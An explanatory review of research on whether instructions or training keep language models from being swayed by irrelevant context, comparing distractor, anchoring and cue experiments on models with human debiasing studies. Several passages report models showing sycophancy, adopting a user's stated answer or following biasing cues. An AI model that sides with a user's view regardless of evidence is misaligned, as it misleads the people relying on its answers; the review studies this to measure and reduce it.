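# Can instructions stop a language model from being swayed by irrelevant context, or does it take training?

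## Irrelevant context and how its influence is measured

A large language model writes its answer from everything in its prompt, which may include information irrelevant to the question. Suppose a problem says that Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches, then asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have together. Anna has 7, so the answer is 12, and Liz's peaches are irrelevant. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one sentence like the one about Liz to school arithmetic problems, and the models of the time got many of the problems wrong that they could otherwise solve.

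Irrelevant context is material in a prompt that should not change the correct answer. Models now read search results, tool outputs, old conversations and users' own guesses before they answer, usually without anyone filtering this material first. Researchers have tried both telling models to disregard whatever doesn't matter and training them until it no longer affects their answers. They have often used ideas that psychologists first tried on people, who can also be swayed by irrelevant context.

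### Distractors, anchors and cues

A distractor is a sentence, document or chat history that is irrelevant to the task but looks usable. Liz's peaches are an example, because a model that includes the irrelevant 4 in its sum gets the wrong answer. Distractors can also be pages long. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave models a random document, a random earlier conversation, or a passage that another model had written to resemble the question. They removed any distractor that turned out to help.

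An anchor is a number that comes before an estimate and pulls the estimate towards it. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it stopped on. People who saw 65 then gave a median estimate of 45 percent, and people who saw 10 gave 25 percent. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with two kinds of anchor. In one, the model says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimates the number. In the other, the prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks what a pelican weighs. A model could reasonably take 2,500 as a clue to the number of fjords, but the slot machine's number is irrelevant to a pelican's weight.

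A cue is text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". A model that goes along with such a remark shows sycophancy, the tendency to side with what the user believes or wants. Other cues involve no opinion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, 2024) put a black square beside the right answer in each worked example and then beside a wrong answer in the real question. They also tried a useless fact about the first letter of option B.

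Misleading premises are similar to cues, but the model has to correct them, not just ignore them. For example, a user might ask in which year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he won it for the photoelectric effect.

### The clean prompt and the cued prompt

In nearly every test in this field, the researcher asks a question on its own (the clean prompt), asks it again with irrelevant material added (the cued prompt), and compares the answers. Ideally nothing else changes, but an extra sentence also makes the prompt longer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps the slot-machine sentence in the control prompt and replaces only the number, using a string of X's of the same length in tokens (the chunks in which a model reads text), so any remaining difference in the answers comes from the number.

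The simplest measure is how much accuracy drops when irrelevant context is added. On the tasks of Lee and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document and 48.0 with the lookalike passages. But in this measure, answers that the added context corrects offset answers that it spoils, and a wrong answer counts the same whether or not the distractor pointed to it.

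Because an average can also hide how fragile a model is, Shi and colleagues report the share of problems that a model solves under every distractor they tried. With a prompt that showed step-by-step working, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95 percent of the problems without distractors and 72 percent of those with them, but it solved only 6 percent under every distractor. This share depends heavily on the number of distractors. Shi and colleagues used about 40 per problem, and a model that failed at random on 5 percent of prompts would get all 40 right only 13 percent of the time. It therefore makes little sense to compare the share between tests with different numbers of distractors.

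The natural way to measure a cue's influence is to count how often it flips the model's answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) count how often a wrong cue makes a model switch to the cued option on questions it gets right with the clean prompt. They also count how often a correct cue makes it switch to the right answer on questions it gets wrong with the clean prompt. Both counts are needed to measure what they call selectivity, which is resisting wrong cues while still using correct ones.

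Chua and colleagues tested only cues that pointed to wrong answers. They measured a cue's influence as how often the model chose the cued answer minus how often it would have chosen that answer without the cue. For GPT-3.5 and the black squares, the difference was 52 percentage points.

Flip counts can also mislead when a model favours one answer. Gupta and colleagues found that after one kind of training, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered D on 54 percent of clean questions. Such a model will seem to resist cues towards A, B and C because of its habit of answering D, not because of its judgement.

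In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) use a finer measure, the distance from the blinded answer. They gave models yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They compared the log-odds of "yes", which can shift even when the final answer stays the same. Adding race and gender shifted the log-odds by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. Starting from an even chance of "yes", an increase of 3.85 would raise the probability to about 98 percent.

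This works for a single decision, which is impossible with people, because a loan officer who has learned the applicant's gender can't repeat the decision without knowing it. Gupta and colleagues average the size of each shift regardless of direction, so shifts up and down don't cancel. However, the measurement comes from the model's first token, and in their own experiments the answer read off that token disagreed with the one the model wrote out on up to a fifth of prompts.

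### The anchoring index

Estimates need a different measure, since they are more or less close and seldom simply right or wrong. The standard one goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor, then set the anchors for other people at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. That made the anchors about equally extreme on every question, so results from different questions could go into one pool. The index itself is a ratio:

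anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do, as they would if people copied them. In the wheel of fortune experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 led to estimates of 25 and 45, so the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

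For quantities that can run from tens to millions, the high anchor swamps the low one in this formula. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses logarithms instead, so that being twice too high counts the same as being twice too low:

log anchoring index = ln(high estimate / low estimate) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

If the true value of a quantity is 100, Jhang multiplies and divides it by 1.5 to get anchors of 150 and 66.7. If the model answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one, the index is ln(110/95) divided by ln(150/66.7), or 0.147/0.811, which is about 0.18. The plain formula also gives 0.18 because these anchors are close together. With anchors of 1,000 and 10 and estimates of 200 and 50, the log version gives 0.30 and the plain one 0.15.

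A low index is hard to interpret because it can depend on the questions asked. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and got a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, which the model could know nothing about. A researcher can therefore get almost any result from this model by choosing the questions.

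Low scores can also reflect poor ability at the task. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted the errors in a passage, sometimes after the prompt had suggested a count. Two Gemini models scored below 0.2 on a related index, but they kept undercounting even when the prompt supplied a number, so their low scores do not indicate resistance. GPT-5.4 scored 1.93 on the same index, which shows that scores can exceed 1.

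Small choices in the calculation also affect the result. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, so an estimate that moves away from the anchor still counts as anchoring. For the slot-machine version, they measure the relative change between an answer with the stray number and one without it. Two answers from the same model can differ by chance, so they also require the difference to be statistically significant. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) varied the model, wording, anchor, question and treatment of outliers, which produced 2,430 ways to run one anchoring study. These could lead to different conclusions, so one index from one prompt is weak evidence.

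### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Bose points out that copying the anchor may be rational when the quantity is invented, because the model has no other number to use. This is a problem for measuring influence and calling it error.

Suppose a prompt mentions the number 150 and explains that a random-number generator produced it. The number carries no information, so it shouldn't affect the model's answer. If the same 150 comes from a reliable reference work, it is evidence, and an uncertain model should shift towards it. An uncertain model that ignored both numbers would score a perfect 0 on the index each time, even though it had ignored useful evidence. Jhang tested several 2026 models with both kinds of source and defined source selectivity as the reliable-source index minus the random-generator index. Low selectivity is not necessarily a flaw, because a model that already knows the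 answer can reasonably ignore both numbers.

Users' opinions are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant than random numbers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) showed models an answer that contradicted their own, either from the user or from a source the prompt described as trustworthy. The new answer was correct on half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Opus looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet, but at least part of what looks like good judgement is a general reluctance to change its answer.

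In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) propose three rules for how much a model should change its answer in response to a claim. It should shift more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, shift more when the claim brings it closer to the truth, and keep an answer that was already correct. They asked 299 American users of language models about the rules, and most agreed with each one.

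Shapira and colleagues would object to judging an update by whether it matches the truth. In their view, whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, since even a good source can turn out to be wrong. That standard seems fairer for a model, which has no answer key, but it is much harder to score, and most of the measures above rely on an answer key.

Researchers disagree even about the stock example, "I believe the answer is B". Chua and colleagues pointed their training cues at a random option, so in their data the remark carries no information about the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues also define a cue as offering no valid evidence, yet they want a good remedy to preserve the influence of correct cues. Their definition and their aim are compatible only if the model has some other way to tell which cues are correct, such as checking them against what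 it already knows.

### The remedies, and what it would mean to remove the influence

Some remedies require no training. A warning tells the model to ignore, or beware of, irrelevant material; Shi and colleagues told models to "feel free to ignore" it. Consider-the-opposite asks the model for reasons why the anchor, the cue or its own first answer may be wrong. Unlike a warning, blinding keeps the material from the model that answers, for instance by removing it from the prompt and sending the edited prompt to a fresh copy.

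The other methods change the model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward it for answers or reasoning that score well. Lee and colleagues, for example, reward reasoning that separates helpful information from noise. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the cued prompt as it does to the clean one. Chua and colleagues have the model answer the clean prompt, then fine-tune it to give the same response to the cued prompt, so they need no correct answers. The categories overlap because consistency training is defined by its goal, which developers can pursue with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

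Most of these remedies reduce the influence of irrelevant context in some settings, but removing that influence entirely is much harder. The model would have to give the same answers with the material as without it, including the same mistakes, because a question it gets wrong on the clean prompt is no evidence of distraction. This would have to hold for kinds of material it was not prepared for, which is why Chua and colleagues train on one cue and test on eight other biases, and why Gupta and colleagues move the cue to new places in the prompt. Accuracy on clean prompts should also not fall, and the model should still change its answer when a reliable source gives it reason to.

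## What people can and cannot correct when they are warned

Many experiments on correcting people's biases use anchors, because people's estimates show both whether a number swayed them and by how much.

### Warnings about anchors

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), the best-known test of a warning, Wilson, Houston and colleagues asked 408 psychology students how many physicians the local phone book listed. All said they knew little about the subject. A control group saw no number beforehand and guessed 219 on average. Everyone else copied down an ID number, judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians, and then made an estimate.

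Seven of the groups also got a warning. The mildest version explained that a number in someone's head can affect their later answers, and asked the students not to let this happen. Other versions added that large numbers push estimates up, or said the ID number was the likely influence. One version falsely claimed that large numbers push estimates down. Some students read the warning before they saw the ID number, and others read it after they had compared the ID number with the number of physicians. One group read the warning only after making an estimate, which they could then change.

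None of the warnings brought estimates back to the control group's level. Students warned before the comparison that large numbers push estimates up guessed 487, 501 or 539 on average, depending on the version and timing of the warning. Students who read the false warning guessed 641 on average. Students who could change their estimates started at an average of 745 and lowered them after the warning, but not to the control group's level.

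If 745 is typical of students who saw the ID number and no warning, the three correct warnings removed between 39 and 49 percent of the anchor's effect on the average guess, although this experiment is known for showing that warnings do nothing. However, each group had only about 45 students, and their guesses varied so much that no anchored group differed significantly from any other. The results are therefore compatible both with warnings that halve the anchor's effect and with warnings that don't change it. The experiment does show that the students took in what they read, because those who read the false warning guessed significantly higher than those who read that large numbers push estimates up.

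The students also misjudged how much the ID number had affected them. Wilson and colleagues asked them to rate its effect on a scale where 5 meant no effect, and they gave themselves 5.23 and other people 5.53. Those who reported no effect had guessed 365, well above the control group's 219. The content and timing of the warning changed students' beliefs about the number's effect on other people, but not on themselves.

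Offering a prize for accuracy didn't help either. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered one group a dinner for two for the best answer to the question about physicians, and another group the same prize for an unrelated question about varieties of rice. The ID number affected estimates of the number of physicians in both groups. The first group thought the number had affected them less than it affected others, but their estimates showed no sign of this.

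### Anchors that people come up with themselves

Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that warnings should help with anchors people generate themselves. For example, someone estimating the temperature at which vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water, which they know is too high, and work downwards. In their view, moving away from a number you know is wrong takes deliberate effort, so a warning or a cash reward can make people adjust further. They thought that a number supplied by someone else instead changes which facts come to mind, and that extra effort does little to correct this. Consistent with their theory, warnings and rewards each affected answers that started from self-generated anchors, but not answers that followed supplied ones.

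The result for warnings, which came from 48 people at a train station in the Boston area, has not held up well. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the experiment with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. Their thorough warning described an estate agent who values a house by thinking of the last one she assessed, then asked people not to rely too much on the first information that came to mind. When people generated their own anchors, those who read the warning adjusted slightly more in one sample, about the same in another and less in the remaining one. When the anchors were supplied, the warning made no difference in any sample.

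In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) report three more replications with 657 people in total. They found strong anchoring but no evidence that a warning changed it, whether people generated the anchor themselves or were given one. FORRT's catalogue of replications has an entry, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, for a related 2006 paper by Epley and Gilovich. The entry lists the 2024 work as a mixed result and a 2021 attempt to replicate the effect of warnings as a failure. A simple warning had seemed to work only for self-generated anchors, and that effect now looks doubtful.

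The evidence on rewards is less settled. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* reports that people often don't know which way to adjust from a supplied anchor, and sometimes believe they have already adjusted too far. When they were sure of the direction, motivating them to be accurate moved their estimates further from the anchor, whether the anchor was supplied or their own. This suggests that Wilson and colleagues' prize may have failed partly because people didn't know which way to adjust, so trying harder helped little.

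*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, also found weaker anchoring, or none, in studies with incentives or debiasing. The overall effect was large, at 0.825 standard deviations, so a high and a low anchor typically separate two groups' estimates by about four-fifths of a standard deviation. But studies that offer incentives may differ from other studies in many ways, so comparing them can't show that incentives caused the weaker anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* makes this objection to earlier meta-analyses and instead varies the conditions within one preregistered study of 1,968 people. It found stronger anchoring when people had a second mental task, which made no difference in the replications by Röseler and colleagues. Researchers therefore still disagree about how much mental effort matters.

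### Wilson and Brekke's conditions

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke had predicted in 1994 that warnings would often fail. They argued that a person can correct an unwanted influence only by meeting four conditions:

1. They are aware of the influence.
2. They are motivated to correct it.
3. They know its direction and its size.
4. They have enough control over their response to make the correction.

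In the experiment with physicians, the prize gave students a reason to correct their estimates, and the fullest warnings made them aware of the influence and its direction. But the students didn't know how large the influence was. A student who has written 745 may accept that the ID number raised her estimate, but she can't know that she would otherwise have written something near 219. She has to rely on her own sense of how suggestible she is, and most people underestimate this.

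Someone who overestimates how much the number swayed them will overcorrect. A warning can even introduce an error if the number had no effect and the person adjusts for it anyway. A warning may therefore seem to work because the average estimate falls to the right level, even though some people corrected too little and others too much.

Courts depend on the same kind of correction when a judge tells jurors to disregard something they have heard. In 2006, Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies of such instructions and found that the instructions didn't reliably remove the influence of inadmissible evidence on verdicts, although jurors may comply better when the judge explains the ruling.

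Whether people disregard information also depends on why they are told to ignore it. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors set aside a recorded confession when the judge ruled it out as unreliable, but it still influenced them when the judge ruled it out because the police had obtained it illegally. An illegal recording can be strong evidence of guilt, so these jurors may have been able to ignore it but lacked what Wilson and Brekke call the motivation. Research on jurors is only a loose guide to the effects of irrelevant context, because courts often ask jurors to ignore information that is relevant.

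### What an anchor brings to mind

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack offer a different explanation, which they call selective accessibility. Suppose someone has to say whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. She considers whether it might cost about that much, which brings expensive cars such as BMWs and Mercedes to mind. When she then estimates the average price, those cars are still the easiest to think of, so her estimate is too high. In their view, she has made a reasonable estimate from a one-sided set of facts, rather than starting at 40,000 and adjusting down too little.

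In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, Chapman and Johnson (1999) found that students judging an apartment looked for what it had in common with the one they compared it with. They asked 24 students what rent they would pay for an apartment after comparing it with a very good or very bad one, the anchor. A computer hid each apartment's location, appearance and safety behind boxes and recorded how long the students kept each box open. In the control condition, they spent 1.61 seconds on the new apartment's best feature when the anchor was good and 1.32 seconds when it was bad. They spent 1.29 seconds on its worst feature when the anchor was good and 1.48 seconds when it was bad.

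Other students had to name the feature that differed most between the two apartments. They looked longest at the features that didn't match the anchor, and the anchor no longer had a significant effect on the rents they offered. Chapman and Johnson could not show conclusively that the change in attention caused the change in rents, because controlling for viewing patterns reduced the anchor's effect only slightly and not significantly.

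Further evidence for the theory came from word recognition. After judging whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below 5°C, people recognised words such as "cold" and "snow" faster. When the anchor was 20°C, they recognised words such as "hot" and "sun" faster. But Adam Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate a key word-recognition result behind the theory, so this evidence is now weak.

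Selective accessibility also implies that a number unrelated to the question should have little influence. But when Wilson and colleagues had students compare 1,930 with the number of local physicians, that figure affected their later estimates of how many countries belong to the United Nations. It can hardly have reminded them of anything about the United Nations. However, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds reduced or absent effects for numbers that people merely come across and for anchors on a different dimension from the estimate, which is closer to what Mussweiler and Strack would expect.

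The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. If people don't know how far the anchor has moved them, telling them would help. If they are reasoning from a one-sided set of facts, they need to think of the missing ones, which a warning doesn't supply.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared asking people to be fair with giving them a specific way to think. They recruited people with strong views for or against the death penalty and had them assess research on whether it deters murder. Stafford (2017) recounts in *How to overcome bias* that one group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing the evidence. Another group was told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

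People asked to be fair still rated the studies that supported their views as better research, just as people had in an earlier experiment without the request. Those who considered the opposite rated both kinds of study even-handedly, and their views did not become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better than a request for fairness in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The studies in the death penalty experiment were relevant evidence about deterrence, but whether the reader liked a study's conclusion should have made no difference.

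Chapman and Johnson tried the same idea on anchors. In 1993 they asked 172 students how likely it was that American troops would go to the former Yugoslavia within a year, after asking whether the chance was above or below an anchor of either 30 or 70 percent. Without further prompting, the average estimates were 29.5 percent after the low anchor and 53.5 after the high one. When students first wrote down a reason that went against their anchor, the averages were 35.3 and 41.5. Writing down a reason that agreed with the anchor made little difference, which suggests that students were already thinking of such reasons.

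The remedy also worked on experts. In Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, an experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and dealerships and asked 60 mechanics and dealers what it was worth. All of them had more than five years' experience and could inspect the car. He said he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, or about 5,000 marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. With half of the experts, he added that a friend had called the figure too high (or too low) and asked for arguments against it.

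Experts who heard nothing about the friend valued the car at 2,520 marks after the low figure and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of 1,043 marks for the same car. For those who had argued against the figure, the gap was 347 marks. On the anchoring index, this result is very close to the one for Yugoslavia:

| Experiment | No reasons | Reasons that agree with the anchor | Reasons against the anchor |
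|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and Johnson, troops to Yugoslavia | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Chapman and Johnson, a Republican president | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Mussweiler and colleagues, value of a car | 0.47 | not tested | 0.16 |

The row on a Republican president comes from an experiment that used the last two digits of each student's social security number as the anchor. Its figures are slopes, which show how many percentage points the estimate rose for each point of the anchor. Most of these students said the number gave them no information about the election, but it still influenced their estimates.

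In all three experiments, reasons against the anchor removed at least about two-thirds of its influence. The samples were small, with 15 experts in each group of the car experiment. In the Yugoslavia experiment, the overall test of whether reasons changed the anchoring effect was not significant, though a narrower test of the predicted pattern was. But the results were similar on three different questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

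In another experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues told 31 students that a process like a wheel of fortune had picked the anchors, 20 or 80 percent, for questions about German politics. Some students then had to list three arguments for a high probability, and others three for a low one. The arguments shifted estimates in the direction they supported, whichever anchor the student had seen, but the anchors still pulled estimates up or down roughly as before. Arguments against the anchor therefore countered its effect without removing it.

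Considering the opposite can also overcorrect. When students gave no arguments, estimates after the high anchor were 0.76 standard deviations above those after the low anchor. When students argued against the anchor, estimates after the high anchor were 0.38 standard deviations below those after the low anchor. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact size of this reversal means little.

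Mussweiler and colleagues argue that considering the opposite is easier than correcting an estimate directly, because people needn't know the direction or size of the bias. They needn't know the size, but it is less clear that they needn't know the direction. In the car experiment, the experimenter supplied the direction by saying that a friend thought the price too high or too low, so the experts didn't have to notice that they needed a counter-argument or work out its direction. It is much harder to show that people will use the strategy well on their own, when nobody has pointed out the number that may be misleading them.

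### When more counter-arguments make things worse

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that asking people for many counter-arguments can do more harm than good. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was likely all along. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won and then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

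In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who didn't learn the result gave the eventual winner a 48 percent chance. Those who learned the result but listed no alternatives to it said they would have given the winner 58 percent. Students asked to list two alternatives said 54 percent, which was not significantly lower. Those asked for ten said 68 percent, the highest estimate of any group, even though they listed almost nine on average and so had the most arguments against the actual outcome.

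Sanna and colleagues think this happened because students found it hard to think of ten alternatives and took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. Participants were asked for either four or twelve ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Asking for twelve increased the bias, except among people who put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was towards less bias.

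These experiments concern known outcomes, not anchors, and they don't show how many reasons people can be asked for before the exercise does more harm than good. In the car experiment, the experts listed between one and three arguments on average, and those who listed more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates. Listing a few good reasons seems to help, but people who struggle to fill a quota can conclude that the original answer was right.

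Reviews of such debiasing techniques are favourable but imprecise. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* covers 87 studies and counts 60 interventions as at least partly successful, including many that used thinking strategies such as considering the opposite. But "partly successful" can describe a large effect or a tiny one, and the count depends on which studies researchers chose to publish.

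### Blinding and training

The surest way to protect people from an anchor is not to show it to them. The control group in the experiment with physicians had no ID number to correct for, so its members didn't need to know the direction or size of a bias. Their answers could still be wrong for other reasons.

This is why scientists use blinding, which means measuring results without knowing which samples received the treatment. According to Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015), Australian biologists reviewed 900,000 experiments and found results 27 percent stronger in those that were not blind. Blind and non-blind studies may differ in other ways, so scientists' expectations may not account for the whole gap.

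Blinding has to happen before exposure, and someone has to decide what to hide. For example, a judge who rules a confession inadmissible has usually heard about it, even if the jury hasn't. Blinding also removes useful information along with the misleading kind if whoever decides what to hide misjudges what is relevant.

Training, by contrast, is meant to help people when nobody has filtered the material they see. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments in which people played a computer game or watched a video that taught them about several biases. One of the experiments covered anchoring. The game gave players feedback on their own mistakes and a chance to practise. It reduced bias by about a third or more immediately afterwards and by about a quarter or more at least two months later. The video reduced bias by a little under a fifth at first, and that benefit also lasted.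 A single session therefore had a moderate and fairly durable effect, and practice with feedback seemed to help more than explanation alone.

Those tests measured biases that the training had just covered. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge looked for an effect outside the laboratory among 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. Each student solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Some happened to be trained before the case and others after it, and nobody told them that the two were connected. Those trained before the case were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial hypothesis.

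This is good evidence that training can carry over to a new setting without a reminder, although the students' timetables, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first. It is not evidence of transfer to a new bias, because the training covered confirmation bias and the case measured that same bias. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training among students, with 10,941 participants and 383 measured effects. That is about 200 people and seven effects per trial, so an encouraging result from one trial is little evidence of how widely training works.

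### Four predictions for language models

A language model has no pride in its own objectivity and no memory of the last house it valued, so these experiments can only suggest what to expect from it. If models respond to the same remedies as people do, then:

1. A bare warning will do little, or will overcorrect, because it doesn't convey how far the irrelevant material has moved the answer.
2. Evidence against an anchor or cue will remove part of its influence. This should work better when the prompt says which way the material is likely to mislead, and a demand for a long list of reasons may undo the benefit.
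3. Never seeing the material will work best, provided that whoever removes it can tell what is irrelevant.
4. Training will help and its effects will last, but they will transfer unevenly, more readily to new settings than to kinds of influence that the training left out.

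## The case for telling the model to ignore irrelevant information

There is a good argument that telling a model to ignore irrelevant context could help, even though similar warnings do little for people. The students in the experiment with physicians didn't know the right number, so they had to guess how far the ID number had moved their estimate and correct for it. A model adding up Elsa's and Anna's apples doesn't need to make such a correction. It can already do the sum, and it gets the right answer as long as it leaves out Liz's peaches.

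On this view, the model often has the ability it needs, and one sentence telling it that the prompt may contain irrelevant information could be enough. Exam problems rarely include information that the solver doesn't need, so learning from them may lead a model to treat every number as part of the problem.

An instruction also takes little effort to add. A developer can delete it if it does harm, and can use it on a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) only another company can change. It is also easy to adapt to a particular task. For example, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests a warning that tells a model grading summaries to disregard earlier scores.

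### The arithmetic experiment of 2023

The best-known evidence for telling a model to ignore irrelevant information comes from Shi and colleagues. Their study is dated because it used OpenAI models from 2022, but researchers still cite it as a sign that such instructions work.

The researchers began with 1,000 school arithmetic problems and picked 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. To make each variant, they used a template to add one irrelevant sentence to a problem. The sentence could be on or off the problem's topic, mention a relative of someone in the problem or a stranger, and contain a number similar in size to those in the problem or very different. In a problem about fairground tickets, it might say that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day, or give the shoe size of someone called Ada. This produced 58,052 variants, which they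 called GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). They checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers, and tested models on a random 4,000 variants.

The basic prompt showed the model one solved problem, with its working, before the problem to solve. Shi and colleagues put this instruction at the top: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." They also tried a solved problem that contained a distractor, and a majority vote over 20 attempts at each problem. These are the results for Codex:

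| Prompt | Accuracy with a distractor (%) | Problems solved under every distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One solved problem | 72.4 | 6 |
| The same, with the instruction | 77.8 | 15 |
| Solved problem contains a distractor | 76.8 | 14 |
| Solved problem contains a distractor, with the instruction | 78.1 | 17 |
| One solved problem, majority vote over 20 attempts | 88.1 | 30 |

Codex solved 95 percent of the problems without distractors. Adding distractors lowered its accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, and the instruction recovered 5.4 of those points, or about a quarter. Showing the model how to skip a distractor worked about as well as telling it to, and doing both was little better than doing either alone.

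Voting, the most effective remedy in the table, doesn't mention irrelevant information. It runs the model 20 times and picks the most common answer, which works because the model's wrong answers vary while its correct answers agree. For 99.7 percent of the problems, at least one of the 20 answers was right, which is the best evidence that the model could solve them. Some of those right answers may have been lucky, though, and Shi and colleagues had picked problems that a model could solve.

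The instruction did not clearly reduce accuracy on problems without added distractors. Adding it to the basic prompt changed accuracy from 60.3 to 58.8 percent on one set of these problems and from 77.6 to 78.7 percent on another.

### How a stray number gets into the working

One of the problems asks how much Maria will spend on soap in a year if each bar costs $8 and lasts two months. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48, which the model got right. Shi and colleagues then added to the problem that Maria's neighbour buys new shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months.

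One of their prompting methods has the model break a problem into smaller questions before answering. The model's first question was now how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months. It wrote that she buys a new bar every 10 months, multiplied $8 by 10 to get $80, and multiplied $80 by 12 to get $960. The model had included the neighbour's 10 in its plan and based the later steps on it.

With ordinary step-by-step working, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. It didn't use the irrelevant 10, but it failed to account for each bar lasting two months. A model can leave out the irrelevant number and still go wrong because of the sentence containing it, and it is less obvious how an instruction to ignore that sentence would prevent this. Lee and colleagues found that newer models pay far more attention to the distractor's words when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly,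 though this doesn't show which causes which.

### What the two measures say together

With the instruction, the model answered 77.8 percent of prompts correctly but solved only 15 of the 100 problems under every distractor. If its mistakes had been random, a model with that accuracy would have solved almost none of the problems under all of about 40 distractors. So the mistakes are concentrated in certain problems, while the model solves others whatever sentence is added. The instruction raised the number of problems solved under every distractor from 6 to 15, which is a real gain, but the model still failed about 80 problems that it could otherwise solve when given at least one of the distractors.

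Which of the two numbers matters depends on where the irrelevant text comes from. The average is a fair guide to what the instruction will do for someone who pastes in a cluttered email, but it is of little use when someone else can keep trying sentences until one misleads the model.

The results by type of distractor also suggest that the model needed more than to know that a problem might contain irrelevant information. Without the instruction, it solved 80.7 percent of problems when the irrelevant sentence was off-topic and 63.1 percent when it was on-topic. It was already ignoring many of the off-topic sentences, but had more trouble recognising that the on-topic ones were irrelevant. A general warning about irrelevant information doesn't identify which sentence is irrelevant.

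The gain also depended on the rest of the prompt. On problems that took more than two steps, the instruction added 5.2 points when the prompt contained one solved problem, but only 1.2 points when it contained four. On questions about long accounts of football games, which naturally include details the question doesn't need, the instruction added 1.0 to 2.6 points, depending on the model and the prompt.

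### Newer models and text that tilts a decision

Irrelevant details still mislead newer models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two distractors to school math problems in Bangla lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 percent. But recent tests of instructions tend to use text that biases a judgement, which is a harder test of the view that instructions work than an irrelevant number in a math problem.

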